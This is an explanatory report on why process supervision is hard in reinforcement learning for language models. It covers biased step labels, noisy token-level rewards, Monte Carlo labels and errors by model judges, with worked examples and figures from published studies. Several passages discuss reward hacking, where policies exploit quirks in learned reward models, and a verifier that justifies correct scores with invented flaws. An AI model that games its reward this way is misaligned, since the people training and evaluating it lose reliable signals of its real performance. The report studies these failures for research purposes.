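# How Process Supervision Fails in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models: Biased Labels, Reward Hacking, Noisy Fine-Grained Rewards and Rarely Repeated States

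## What is process supervision, and how does it enter reinforcement learning?

Process supervision trains a language model with feedback on the individual steps of its work, such as the lines of a mathematical solution. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result.

Researchers first compared process and outcome supervision for language models on school mathematics, where solutions divide naturally into lines. They have since applied process supervision to agents, which are language models that work through a task over many turns by calling tools, browsing web pages or editing code. Step-level feedback is mainly used to pick the best of several finished answers or to train the model itself through reinforcement learning, which has proved much harder.

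### Reinforcement learning for a language model

Reinforcement learning scores a system's actions and makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The *policy* is the language model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to its next outputs. A *trajectory* is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final answer or last action. The *state* is the information the policy acts on at a given point. For a mathematics problem, this is the prompt and the text so far; for an agent, it is the current observation, with or without the history. A *step* is the unit that receives its own feedback, which may be a line of reasoning, a paragraph, or one turn of an agent.

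An *outcome reward* is a single score for the whole trajectory, often 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. A *process reward* is a score for one step or one token (a word or piece of a word) in the trajectory. The *return* is the total reward from a given step to the end, sometimes with later rewards discounted. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the aim of training as maximizing the expected return, and distinguishes methods by where the rewards fall: on the last token only, on the last token of each step, or on every token.

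A return means little on its own. A score of 1 is unremarkable on a problem that the policy always solves, and valuable on one that it solves once in fifty attempts. Trainers therefore subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of what the policy would normally get. The difference is the *advantage*, and it sets the direction and size of the update:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

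Here $J$ is the expected return, $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ is the output the policy chose in that state, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave that output, and $A_t$ is the advantage. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the output more likely. The update moves them in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

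*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes a range of training methods in this form. The multiplier is 1 for every token in ordinary fine-tuning on chosen examples, while in reinforcement learning it depends on the reward. Process supervision is meant to make the multiplier differ from one part of an answer to another.

### One score for every token

The same report introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which most of the work in this field now uses or modifies. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the return at each token, and takes that prediction as the baseline. GRPO saves the cost of the second network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, scores them, and measures each answer against the others:

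$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The full algorithm also limits how much one update can change the probabilities and usually penalises drift from a reference model. Neither affects the point that follows.

Take a problem that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, show in a picture of their labelling tool. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the task is to find the numerator, which is 14. Suppose that the policy produces four answers, invented here for illustration:

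| Answer | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 5x = 6x − 14 | x = 14 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 5x = 6x − 7 | x = 7 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 5x = 2(7 − 3x) | 5x = 14 − 6x | x = 14/11 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 5x = 6x + 14 | x = 14 | 1 | +1 |

The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and the incorrect ones get −1. The only reward comes at the end, so the return and the advantage are the same at every point in an answer.

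Answer 4 contains two mistakes that cancel. Its second line has the wrong sign and should lead to x = −14, and its third line drops the minus. Both lines receive +1, exactly as the sound lines of answer 1 do. Answer 2 opens with a correct equation, and that equation receives −1 because of a slip one line later. (Had all four answers scored alike, there would have been nothing to compare. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) accordingly trains only on groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.)

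Much of this evens out, but only over many samples. A sign error usually leads to a wrong result, so updates against it will outnumber updates that reinforce it. This fails wherever bad reasoning reaches the right answer often enough. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by reinforcement learning on the final answer alone. Human raters found at least one wrong step in about 20 percent of the solutions that ended correctly. This estimate is rough, ranging from 8 percent if both raters had to agree on the error to 32 percent if one was enough.

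This difficulty is called the *credit-assignment problem*. The trainer gets one score at the end and has to work out which parts of the trajectory earned it. The problem gets worse as trajectories get longer. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts a single mathematical answer at 500 to more than 30,000 tokens. Agents commonly run for 10 to 100 turns or more, and in one software-engineering set-up they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and the task fails, dozens of sensible later actions receive the same penalty.

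In the process-supervised version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a scoring model rates each step of each answer. The algorithm normalises these scores by the mean and standard deviation of all step scores in the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. Suppose the three lines of answer 4 have normalised scores of +0.6, −1.4 and −0.4. The tokens in line 1 then get an advantage of −1.2, those in line 2 get −1.8, and those in line 3 get −0.4. Line 2, which contains the sign error, gets the lowest advantage even though the answer as a whole was correct. Line 1 also gets a negative advantage, despite its positive score, because its sum includes the scores of the later lines.

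### Where step scores come from

The most direct way to score steps is to have people label them. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a step that is false or that has to be undone to reach the right answer. They counted every earlier step as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues had people mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and released the result as PRM800K, which contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

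Scoring steps with rules takes fewer resources where suitable rules exist. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agents, gives the example of a code-writing system that judges individual lines by compiling the program and running tests. A third option is a *judge*, a language model prompted or trained to assess steps in words or scores. All of these methods are harder to use with agents because, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the correctness of an individual action "is not clear-cut" and people estimate it from the outcome.

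The value of a step in a mathematical solution can also be estimated from the outcomes that follow it, without human labels. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, Wang, Li and colleagues cut a solution off after the step, had a language model complete it eight times, and counted how many completions ended correctly. The result is called a *Monte Carlo label*. If three of the eight completions are correct, the soft label is 3/8 = 0.375, and the hard label is 1 because at least one completion is correct. They annotated about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to problems from MATH, a harder collection of competition questions.

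Labels of either kind cover a fixed set of text, whereas reinforcement learning produces new text with every update. The usual solution is a *process reward model*, or PRM, which learns from labelled steps and then scores steps it has never seen. Wang and colleagues trained one on their hard labels and used it to reward Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, at the end of every step. Mistral's accuracy rose from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on MATH. Training the same model with an outcome reward model, which scores whole solutions, raised accuracy to 81.8 and 31.3 percent, about two points less on each benchmark.

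An *implicit process reward* dispenses with step labels altogether. It compares the probabilities that two language models give to the same token:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Each token's reward is $\beta \log(\pi_\phi / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\pi_\phi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the trained model and a reference model give the token, and $\beta$ is a scale factor. The model $\pi_\phi$ is trained on whole answers with outcome labels, so that the sum of these rewards is high for correct answers and low for incorrect ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, a token to which $\pi_\phi$ gives probability 0.6 and the reference gives 0.3 receives 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07; with the two probabilities swapped it receives −0.07. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained such models on 33,000 instructions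 with eight solutions each and tested them on ranking finished answers. Adding step-level data brought no further gain, which surprised the researchers. PRIME, a 2025 method, used the same log-ratios in reinforcement learning, as a reward for each token while the policy trains.

The last source doesn't require a scorer. If several trajectories pass through the same state and take different actions there, a trainer can compare their outcomes and credit the actions accordingly. Monte Carlo labels and implicit rewards also depend on final outcomes, but they give each step a score that a trainer can use as a reward. Comparison at repeated states only divides the outcome reward more finely. It is process supervision in a broad sense, and this report covers it because it addresses the same credit-assignment problem and is an alternative to the other methods.

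### From early promise to DeepSeek-R1

Uesato and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of process supervision with training on final answers alone, and found mixed support for the former. A model trained only on final answers got 23.5 percent of them wrong, close to the 22.3 percent for a model trained to imitate human solutions. But sound reasoning required either step-level feedback or a learned reward model that behaved like it.

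In their reinforcement learning with a PRM, the policy proposed 96 candidates for each next step, the PRM picked one, and the policy trained on the completed solution. This gave a final-answer error of 12.9 percent, and 3.8 percent of the solutions with correct answers contained wrong steps. The same procedure with a reward model trained only on outcomes, which picked among whole solutions, gave 12.7 and 3.4 percent, so the step labels brought no further improvement at that stage. One likely reason is that the outcome-trained model's step-by-step predictions agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. The researchers warned that this may be specific to GSM8K.

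Six months later, the case for process supervision looked much stronger. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to choose among many sampled solutions to each problem. It picked a correct one for 78.2 percent of a representative set of MATH problems, beating both an outcome reward model and majority voting. On recent science and mathematics exams, choosing among 100 samples per problem, the PRM reached 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome model. But the study deliberately left out reinforcement learning. At each scale, one fixed model generated all the solutions, and the researchers did not train it against the PRM's scores. The results show that a PRM can recognise good solutions, but not what happens when thousands of updates train a policy to produce text that the PRM scores highly.

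Early trials of that kind were encouraging. Besides the Math-Shepherd result, *DeepSeekMath* found that GRPO worked better with process supervision than with outcome supervision on two benchmarks, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model. In January 2025 the same company published *DeepSeek-R1*, which lists PRMs under "Unsuccessful Attempts". The model it describes learned long chains of reasoning from rule-based rewards for correct answers and correct format. The first version, trained by reinforcement learning alone, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

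DeepSeek-AI gave three reasons:

- It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic annotation may be unsatisfactory, and annotation by hand does not scale up.
- A PRM that is itself a model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", where *reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. Retraining the PRM to keep up costs extra computing resources and complicates the whole procedure.

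The company still considered PRMs good at reranking answers and guiding a search, but said that in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefit was small compared with the computation they added.

This verdict comes from people who had made step rewards work at a smaller scale, so inexperience is unlikely to explain it. But DeepSeek-AI gives no measurements in the passage, and it states that the failures do not prove the approach incapable of producing good reasoning models. Only the first two reasons are specific to process supervision. The third is reward hacking, and because of that risk DeepSeek-AI avoided all neural reward models for its reasoning tasks, including those that score only outcomes.

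Research on step rewards continued regardless. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still used a fifth of PRM800K, after removing duplicates, as the step-labelled data for its main experiments. Other groups have kept the step-level signal but dropped the separately trained PRM. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) derives its signal from changes in the policy's own confidence. Under the same GRPO procedure, it outperformed a publicly available PRM at two model sizes, with shorter reasoning. Some researchers still distrust PRMs as the main reward, and *VeriGate* (2026) repeats the warning that policies exploit systematic quirks in them.

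### Four failures and the methods charged with them

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, September 2025) says in its abstract that attempts to bring process supervision into reinforcement learning suffer from biased annotation, reward hacking, high variance from overly fine-grained rewards, and failures when state overlap is rare. *State overlap* is the extent to which different trajectories for one task pass through the same state. The rest of this account is organised around these four problems.

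The body of the paper links each problem to a family of methods. It associates biased annotation and reward hacking with step labels that people design by hand, such as fixed rewards for running a tool, and with labels from model judges, which it also calls noisy and inconsistent across domains. It criticizes implicit process rewards for single tokens, as in PRIME, for high variance. It objects that methods such as GiGPO compare actions taken in identical states, which rarely occur.

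Liu and colleagues make these criticisms of competing methods in a paper that proposes their own method as the remedy, so each criticism needs checking separately. Their account of what causes the problems is also open to dispute. DeepSeek-AI attributed reward hacking to learned PRMs, while Liu and colleagues attribute it mainly to labels made by hand or by a judge.

Labels are biased when they err in a consistent direction, so collecting more of them does not cancel the error. Reward hacking occurs when the policy learns to produce text or actions that receive step rewards without bringing the task closer to completion. Very fine-grained rewards add noise because each token's score is an unreliable estimate of what that token contributed, and a long trajectory contains many tokens. Methods that compare actions taken at repeated states fail when a state appears in only one trajectory, because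 there is no second action to compare.

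## How do step labels from people, hand-written rules and model judges become biased?

More samples can make up for random errors in step labels, but not for errors in a consistent direction. Suppose a scorer should give 1 to a correct step and 0 to a wrong one, but flips a fifth of its labels at random. Correct steps then average 0.8 and wrong steps 0.2. Correct steps still score higher on average, so with enough samples the updates still favour them. Now suppose the scorer also rejects nine out of ten correct steps that use an unfamiliar method. These steps average 0.1, which is below the average for wrong steps. More labels would only give a more precise estimate of that 0.1, and training on them would make the unfamiliar method rarer.

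Some consistent errors are harmless. If a scorer adds the same amount to every step's score, GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. Bias is harmful when it depends on something other than the quality of the step, such as its style or subject.

### What the labels in PRM800K record

Lightman and colleagues labelled PRM800K carefully, but their rules still limit what a model can learn from it. They defined a neutral step as appropriate in context, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. Everything else was negative, so a correct step that was hard to check received the same label as a plain mistake. The labelling rubric of *VersaPRM* (2025), a PRM for several subjects, likewise assigns BAD to any step that takes extensive effort to verify. Such rules make labels more dependable, but they also penalise large jumps in reasoning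 that happen to be correct.

About 95 percent of the labels come from the project's second phase, in which the researchers ranked sampled solutions with their current best PRM and mostly showed labellers the highest-scoring ones that ended in a wrong answer. They chose these because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a simulation with smaller models, a similar selection rule made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient. The selection also skewed the dataset, so that only 14.2 percent of the labelled solutions end correctly, although 73.1 percent of the labelled steps are correct. Many of the positive labels therefore belong to the early steps of solutions that later went wrong.

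In that phase labellers also stopped at the first negative step. This kept costs down and made the comparison with outcome supervision simpler, because both methods then give the same information about a correct solution. One solution in the dataset is an attempt to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. Its first two lines describe a plan, and the labeller rated them neutral. The third wrongly factorises 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, and the remaining thirteen lines have no labels. One of those lines correctly concludes that 20! contains eighteen factors of 2, which does not depend on the earlier mistake.

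People also disagree about how to label steps. OpenAI accepted labellers who matched the researchers' own labels at least 75 percent of the time on 30 screening questions, and later removed those whose labelling quality declined.

### When is a step correct?

Stopping labeling at the first error suits solutions in which one mistake invalidates everything after it. But reasoning models often try an approach, notice a problem and go back. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that the principle that a solution is correct exactly when all its steps are correct holds only without such backtracking.

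Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, proposed two rules for labelling the steps after a mistake. A step that builds on the mistake is also wrong, but a step that corrects it or starts a sound new approach is correct. The table applies this convention and two older ones to an invented solution of the fraction problem from the previous section:

| Line | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
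|---|---|---|---|
| 5x = 2(3x − 7) | correct | positive | correct |
| 5x = 6x + 14 | incorrect | negative | incorrect |
| x = −14 | incorrect | no label | incorrect |
| Check: −14/−49 is 2/7, not 2/5. The sign was wrong, so 5x = 6x − 14 | incorrect | no label | correct |
| x = 14 | incorrect | no label | correct |

The oldest labeling convention gives a step that corrects an error the same label as the step that made the error. A policy trained on such labels would learn not to correct itself.

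Existing PRMs have trouble with self-correction. Yang and colleagues tested three on solutions with correct final answers. The PRMs recognised 98, 79 and 93 percent of the solutions without mistakes as correct, but only 88, 27 and 59 percent of those that contained a mistake and its correction. First-error labels cannot fully explain this, because one of the three was the Math-Shepherd model, which learned from sampled continuations. In a separate test on individual steps of long reasoning, a PRM trained on PRM800K accepted 96 percent of the correct steps, but only 64 percent of the steps it accepted were correct. The test labels came from OpenAI's o1 model and manual annotation.

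Even the location of the first error depends on the labelling convention. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a verifier that flags the first step that lacks a justification. In the benchmark ProcessBench, people marked the first error in mathematical solutions, counting a missing justification only if it affected the solution's validity. The verifier can therefore flag some true but unjustified steps that ProcessBench accepts. The researchers suspect that this difference accounts for most of the verifier's disagreement with ProcessBench, but they have not tested this directly.

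Researchers also have no agreed way to divide a text into steps. Many split it at blank lines, which often separates an equation from the sentence that explains it, as Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show with examples in *STEPWISER*. They fine-tuned a small model to divide its own solutions into coherent chunks, and the average number of steps per solution fell from 9.6 to 6.0 without loss of accuracy. For most open reasoning models, splitting at blank lines gives more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each, so a scorer has little to judge in any one step.

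A step can be correct and still useless. In the first phase of PRM800K, labellers rated several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from a randomly selected positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress. Models also use many tokens to recheck answers they already have, and *First Try Matters* (2025) found that these rechecks mostly confirm the first answer and seldom correct it. Whether a recheck deserves a reward depends on what the trainer wants, and assessors disagree about it. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a PRM for models that search for documents, and reports how well a frontier model agreed with the PRM's model-written training labels. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.82 on answer steps, 0.52 on searches and only 0.12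 on reasoning steps, for which the labeller had to decide whether a passage added "new useful information". The 0.12 is a rough estimate because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit.

### Rules that score form or similarity

A fixed rule always gives the same output the same score, so it has no random error and any mistake it makes is bias.

The simplest rules reward form and ignore content. A trainer may add a fixed reward whenever a tool call runs without an error, or whenever the reasoning and the answer appear between the required tags. Under the first rule, a search for an irrelevant term earns the reward, and a policy that answers without searching misses it even when no search was needed.

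Stricter rules compare the action with a reference. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) gives two benchmarks as examples. BFCL compares function calls by their syntax trees, which represent the structure of code, and τ-bench checks the final state of a database. The database check accepts any route to the right state but does not score the steps on the way.

A formal proof checker can also introduce bias by rejecting sound work. In an example from *LeanPRM*, a step uses the true fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ. The translation into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, names the relevant lemma in a form that the installed library does not accept, so the check fails and the step gets the label "theorem misapplication".

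He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTool*, reward a policy for matching an expert's action. Their expert trajectories, which other models generated, alternate between reasoning, code and the output of the code. At each turn the trainer gives the policy the expert's history up to that point, samples several candidates for the next turn, and scores each one:

$$r = \mathbb{I}_{\mathrm{fmt}} \cdot \frac{2M}{|a| + |a^*|}$$

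The factor $\mathbb{I}_{\mathrm{fmt}}$ is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 otherwise. The lengths of the policy's action and the expert's action are $|a|$ and $|a^*|$, and $M$ is the total length of the text blocks they share. The formula does not score the reasoning before the action, so the policy can reason in its own way.

Suppose the task is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and the expert wrote `sum(range(1,101))`. In Python, a range leaves out its upper limit, so 101 is right. Three candidates in the correct format would score as follows:

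| Candidate | Result | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sum(range(1,101))` | 5050 | 1.00 | +0.80 |
| `sum(range(1,100))` | 4950 | 0.94 | +0.61 |
| `100*101//2` | 5050 | 0.30 | −1.41 |

The second candidate has an off-by-one mistake and shares 16 of its 17 characters with the expert's code. The third is shorter and gives the right result, but it shares only four characters. Training makes the mistake more likely and the valid alternative less likely. Since every turn starts from the expert's history, the trainer never follows the alternative to its final answer, which would show that it is correct.

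Even so, reinforcement learning with this reward mostly helped. After fine-tuning on the expert trajectories, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 70.4 to 84.7 percent on MATH500 and from 38.3 to 40.4 percent on AIME 2024, though accuracy on AMC 2023 fell from 68.1 to 64.0 percent. Copying a competent expert probably helps a weak model. The bias should matter more once a policy can find solutions that differ from the expert's.

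### What model judges miss and what they invent

A judge can assess the content of a step, so it could accept an alternative route that a text comparison rejects. But judges also miss real errors and report errors that do not exist. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, measured both. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 recent competition problems, and kept 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Fifty-two annotators, most of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or related fields, labelled every step. A step counted as correct only if it was properly justified and did not rest on an earlier mistake. The researchers then tested 29 judges and PRMs, including these:

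| Judge or PRM | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4% | 11.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.3% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.9% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 77.9% | 10.5% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 74.5% | 48.5% |

Most of the judges' errors are wrong steps accepted as correct. The weaker judges accept nearly everything, so they score very well on correct steps. One open 36-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that claimed two polynomials were identical after showing only that they agreed at a single point. Stronger models released since then probably miss fewer errors.

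If these mistakes were random, a majority vote over several verdicts would remove many of them. Pandit and colleagues tried this with gpt-oss-20B at its low reasoning setting, using up to 16 verdicts for each solution, and accuracy hardly changed. Letting the model reason for longer helped much more. They suggest that checking steps is a sequential task, so many verdicts reached after short reasoning cannot replace one reached after longer reasoning. The result is also consistent with the judge repeating the same mistakes in each verdict.

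Different judges may also make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of grading whole texts, three language-model judges re-examined 84 items that another model had confidently got wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 120.7. Adding judges to a panel therefore does not reliably remove bias.

Invented errors are less common than missed ones, but they may affect unusual work most. *SLMJury* (2026) examined the mistakes small judges made on whole solutions. For the three best judges, 60 to 65 percent of mistakes involved accepting a wrong answer. On competition mathematics, the correct solutions they rejected sometimes used uncommon notation or a non-standard derivation. This kind of bias makes valid methods rarer. However, some apparently invented errors are real. In case studies for *Pessimistic Verification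 for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), strong models found many errors that the original benchmark labels had missed.

Agents' steps are harder to label because the value of an action may only become clear later. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 trajectories from four sets of tasks. Annotators labelled 8,509 steps as effective (+1), neutral or exploratory (0), or harmful (−1), and two annotators agreed on 89.1 percent of them. The best of 20 model judges, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on, matched the human label on 81.6 percent of steps and correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, in 65.8 percent of trajectories. The two judges whose mistakes the researchers examined closely both overused the positive label and had the most trouble with neutral steps.

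Accuracy varied widely between domains. The small model Qwen3-4B matched 65.0 percent of the labels on BFCL, which tests tool calls, but only 35.8 percent on GAIA, which requires web research. Much of this gap may come from the same bias in both domains, a tendency to call steps effective. The published step counts imply that roughly 77 percent of BFCL steps and about 38 percent of GAIA steps are positive, so a judge that called every step effective would have those accuracies.

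The human labels may also be biased, because annotators saw suggestions from three language models. A separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without seeing the suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84.1 percent of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions introduced little systematic bias. The final labels matched each model on only 67 to 72 percent of steps, which supports this conclusion.

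Judges can also mistake an agent's description of an action for the action itself. An audit in *OmniStepBench* (2026) found 143 positive judgments that the execution record did not support, some of them for tool calls that the agent had only written out as text. Judges can wrongly reject answers too. In an example from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), an answer described a required software filter, but Claude Opus 4.7 marked the requirement as violated because the answer did not explicitly call the filter a necessary measure.

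### Training the judge to reason, and checking its criticisms

Most PRMs are classifiers that give a score without an explanation. StepWiser (Xiong et al.) trains a judge to write an analysis of each step before giving its verdict. The judge is trained with reinforcement learning and receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the step's label and 0 otherwise. These labels come from sampled continuations, which have their own errors, covered in the next section.

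On ProcessBench, the best 7-billion-parameter StepWiser judge scored 61.9, while a classifier trained on the same kind of labels scored 39.7. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with correct final answers and accuracy on those with incorrect ones, so a judge cannot do well by accepting everything. With a slightly different labelling rule, the full method scored 60.5, and removing the written analysis lowered this to 47.9.

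Leaving the training data unbalanced also lowered it to 47.9, for a different reason. The labels contained more correct steps than wrong ones, so the judge learned to call most steps correct. It got better at recognising correct steps but much worse at finding errors. Xiong and colleagues prevented this by discarding surplus positive examples until the two classes were equal. A judge can become lenient because of the mix of its training labels, even if each label is right, and this part of the bias is easy to remove.

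The researchers used StepWiser to guide a search and to choose solutions for fine-tuning. Models trained on the solutions it chose averaged up to 63.0 percent on two mathematics test sets, compared with 60.9 percent when solutions were chosen by their final answers alone. They did not use StepWiser as a reward for training the policy with reinforcement learning, where the policy could learn to exploit any bias that remains.

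A model judge can give the right score and still justify it with a false explanation. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a verifier that lists the flaws in a proof and then scores the whole proof 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the verifier's reward depended on the format of its response and on how close its score was to an expert's. If the expert scored a proof 0.5 because of a missing case, a verifier that also gave 0.5 but complained about a non-existent algebra mistake would receive the full reward.

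Their remedy was a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. It learned from experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses, and its own rating became a further factor in the reward:

$$R = R_{\mathrm{format}} \cdot R_{\mathrm{score}} \cdot R_{\mathrm{meta}}$$

If the meta-verifier gives the false complaint a 0, the whole reward is now 0. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores remained as accurate as before. However, the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, the same model the verifier had been trained to score well with.

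The method judges whole proofs, but the problem it addresses matters even more for step rewards. If a step scorer correctly detects that a solution is flawed but marks the wrong line, it penalizes sound reasoning and leaves the real mistake unpenalized. Meta-verification offers less protection against missed errors, because it checks only the flaws that the verifier reports. When Shao and colleagues later automated the labelling of new proofs, they ran several independent analyses of each proof to catch more flaws. A proof was labelled 1 if none of the analyses found a legitimate flaw.

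## How do step labels estimated from sampled continuations go wrong?

Wang and colleagues computed Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels by sampling N continuations after a step and counting how many reached the known answer. If K continuations reach it, the soft label is K/N, and the hard label is 1 if K is above zero and 0 otherwise. Both labels depend heavily on the model that generates the continuations, which researchers call the *completer*.

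### The label measures a chance of success

The fraction K/N estimates the probability

$$q_t = \Pr(\text{correct final answer} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t, \text{completer})$$

where $x$ is the problem and $s_1, \dots, s_t$ are the steps so far. This probability depends on the completer as well as on the step. The claim that 481 is prime is false (481 = 13 × 37), but a completer that habitually rechecks factorisations may still finish correctly after reading it.

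*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that the literature uses "process reward model" both for models that judge whether a step is correct and for models that predict whether the solution will eventually succeed. Training on Monte Carlo labels produces the second kind, but many trainers then use it as if it were the first.

Reinforcement learning aims at correct final answers, so it is reasonable to reward the chance of success. If the completer is the current policy, the change in $q_t$ from one step to the next fairly measures what the step contributed, and some methods sample continuations during training to estimate it. A PRM, however, is trained on labels that a fixed completer produced beforehand. It then scores the steps of a policy that may be stronger than the completer, weaker or just different, and that changes with every update.

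### Rescued mistakes and abandoned good steps

The hard rule marks a step good with probability $1 - (1-q)^N$, where $q$ is the completer's chance of success from that step and $N$ is the number of sampled continuations. With $N = 8$, if the completer recovers from a wrong step 20 percent of the time, the rule marks that step good with probability $1 - 0.8^8$, or about 83 percent. If the completer succeeds from a correct step on a hard problem only 10 percent of the time, the rule marks that step bad with probability $0.9^8$, or about 43 percent.

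Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, show that a PRM trained on such labels scored some wrong steps too high and some correct steps too low. One problem was to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101, which gives 40. A solution claimed that 481 is prime and got 484, and the PRM scored that false claim 88.9 out of 100. In another solution, the PRM gave only 40.3 to a correct conversion of the base-3 number 212 to 23.

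Completions can fail even near the end of a successful attempt. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) kept the first 90 percent of each attempt's reasoning and sampled new endings. For short, correct attempts at hard problems, only 74 percent of the new endings were correct on average. Some of those attempts may have reached the right answer by luck, and the paper interprets the low rate as a sign of poor reasoning. Still, eight failures in a row are almost impossible at a 74 percent success rate. The hard rule is therefore likely to reject correct steps mainly when the completer is weak on the problem and much of the work remains.

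In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) found this pattern when they compared sampled labels with human labels on ProcessBench's 3,400 solutions. They defined a completer's *self-confidence* on a problem as how often it solved that problem from scratch. When the sampled labels placed the first error too early, the completer usually had low self-confidence. The stronger completer, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, placed errors too late mostly on problems it usually solved, where it could repair the mistake. Overall, 51.8 percent of the solutions labelled with Qwen2.5-Math-7B were noisy, compared with 56.2 percent of those labelled with Llama-3.1-8B.

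### More samples reduce only part of the error

With $N$ completions, the soft label has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/N}$. For the wrong step with $q = 0.2$, this is 0.14 with 8 completions and 0.035 with 128. As the number of completions grows, this label converges to 0.2 and the label of the correct step on the hard problem converges to 0.1, so the wrong step would have the higher label even with unlimited sampling.

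Hard labels behave worse, because a larger N makes one of the errors more common:

| Completions | Wrong step (q = 0.2) marked good | Correct step (q = 0.1) marked bad |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 66% |
| 8 | 83% | 43% |
| 16 | 97% | 19% |
| 64 | nearly 100% | 0.1% |

Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps of GSM8K solutions by hand. The hard labels matched these human labels 86 percent of the time at N = 4, but their accuracy fell as N grew because more wrong steps were marked correct. The soft labels kept moving closer to the human labels as N grew.

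The 86 percent comes from a small sample of grade-school problems. On a test subset of PRM800K, which contains competition problems, Xie and colleagues found that hard labels from seven completers matched the human labels on only 61 to 67 percent of steps. The largest completer, with 32 billion parameters, reached 63 percent. A bigger completer solves more problems, but it also reaches the right answer more often after a wrong step, and that step is then labeled correct.

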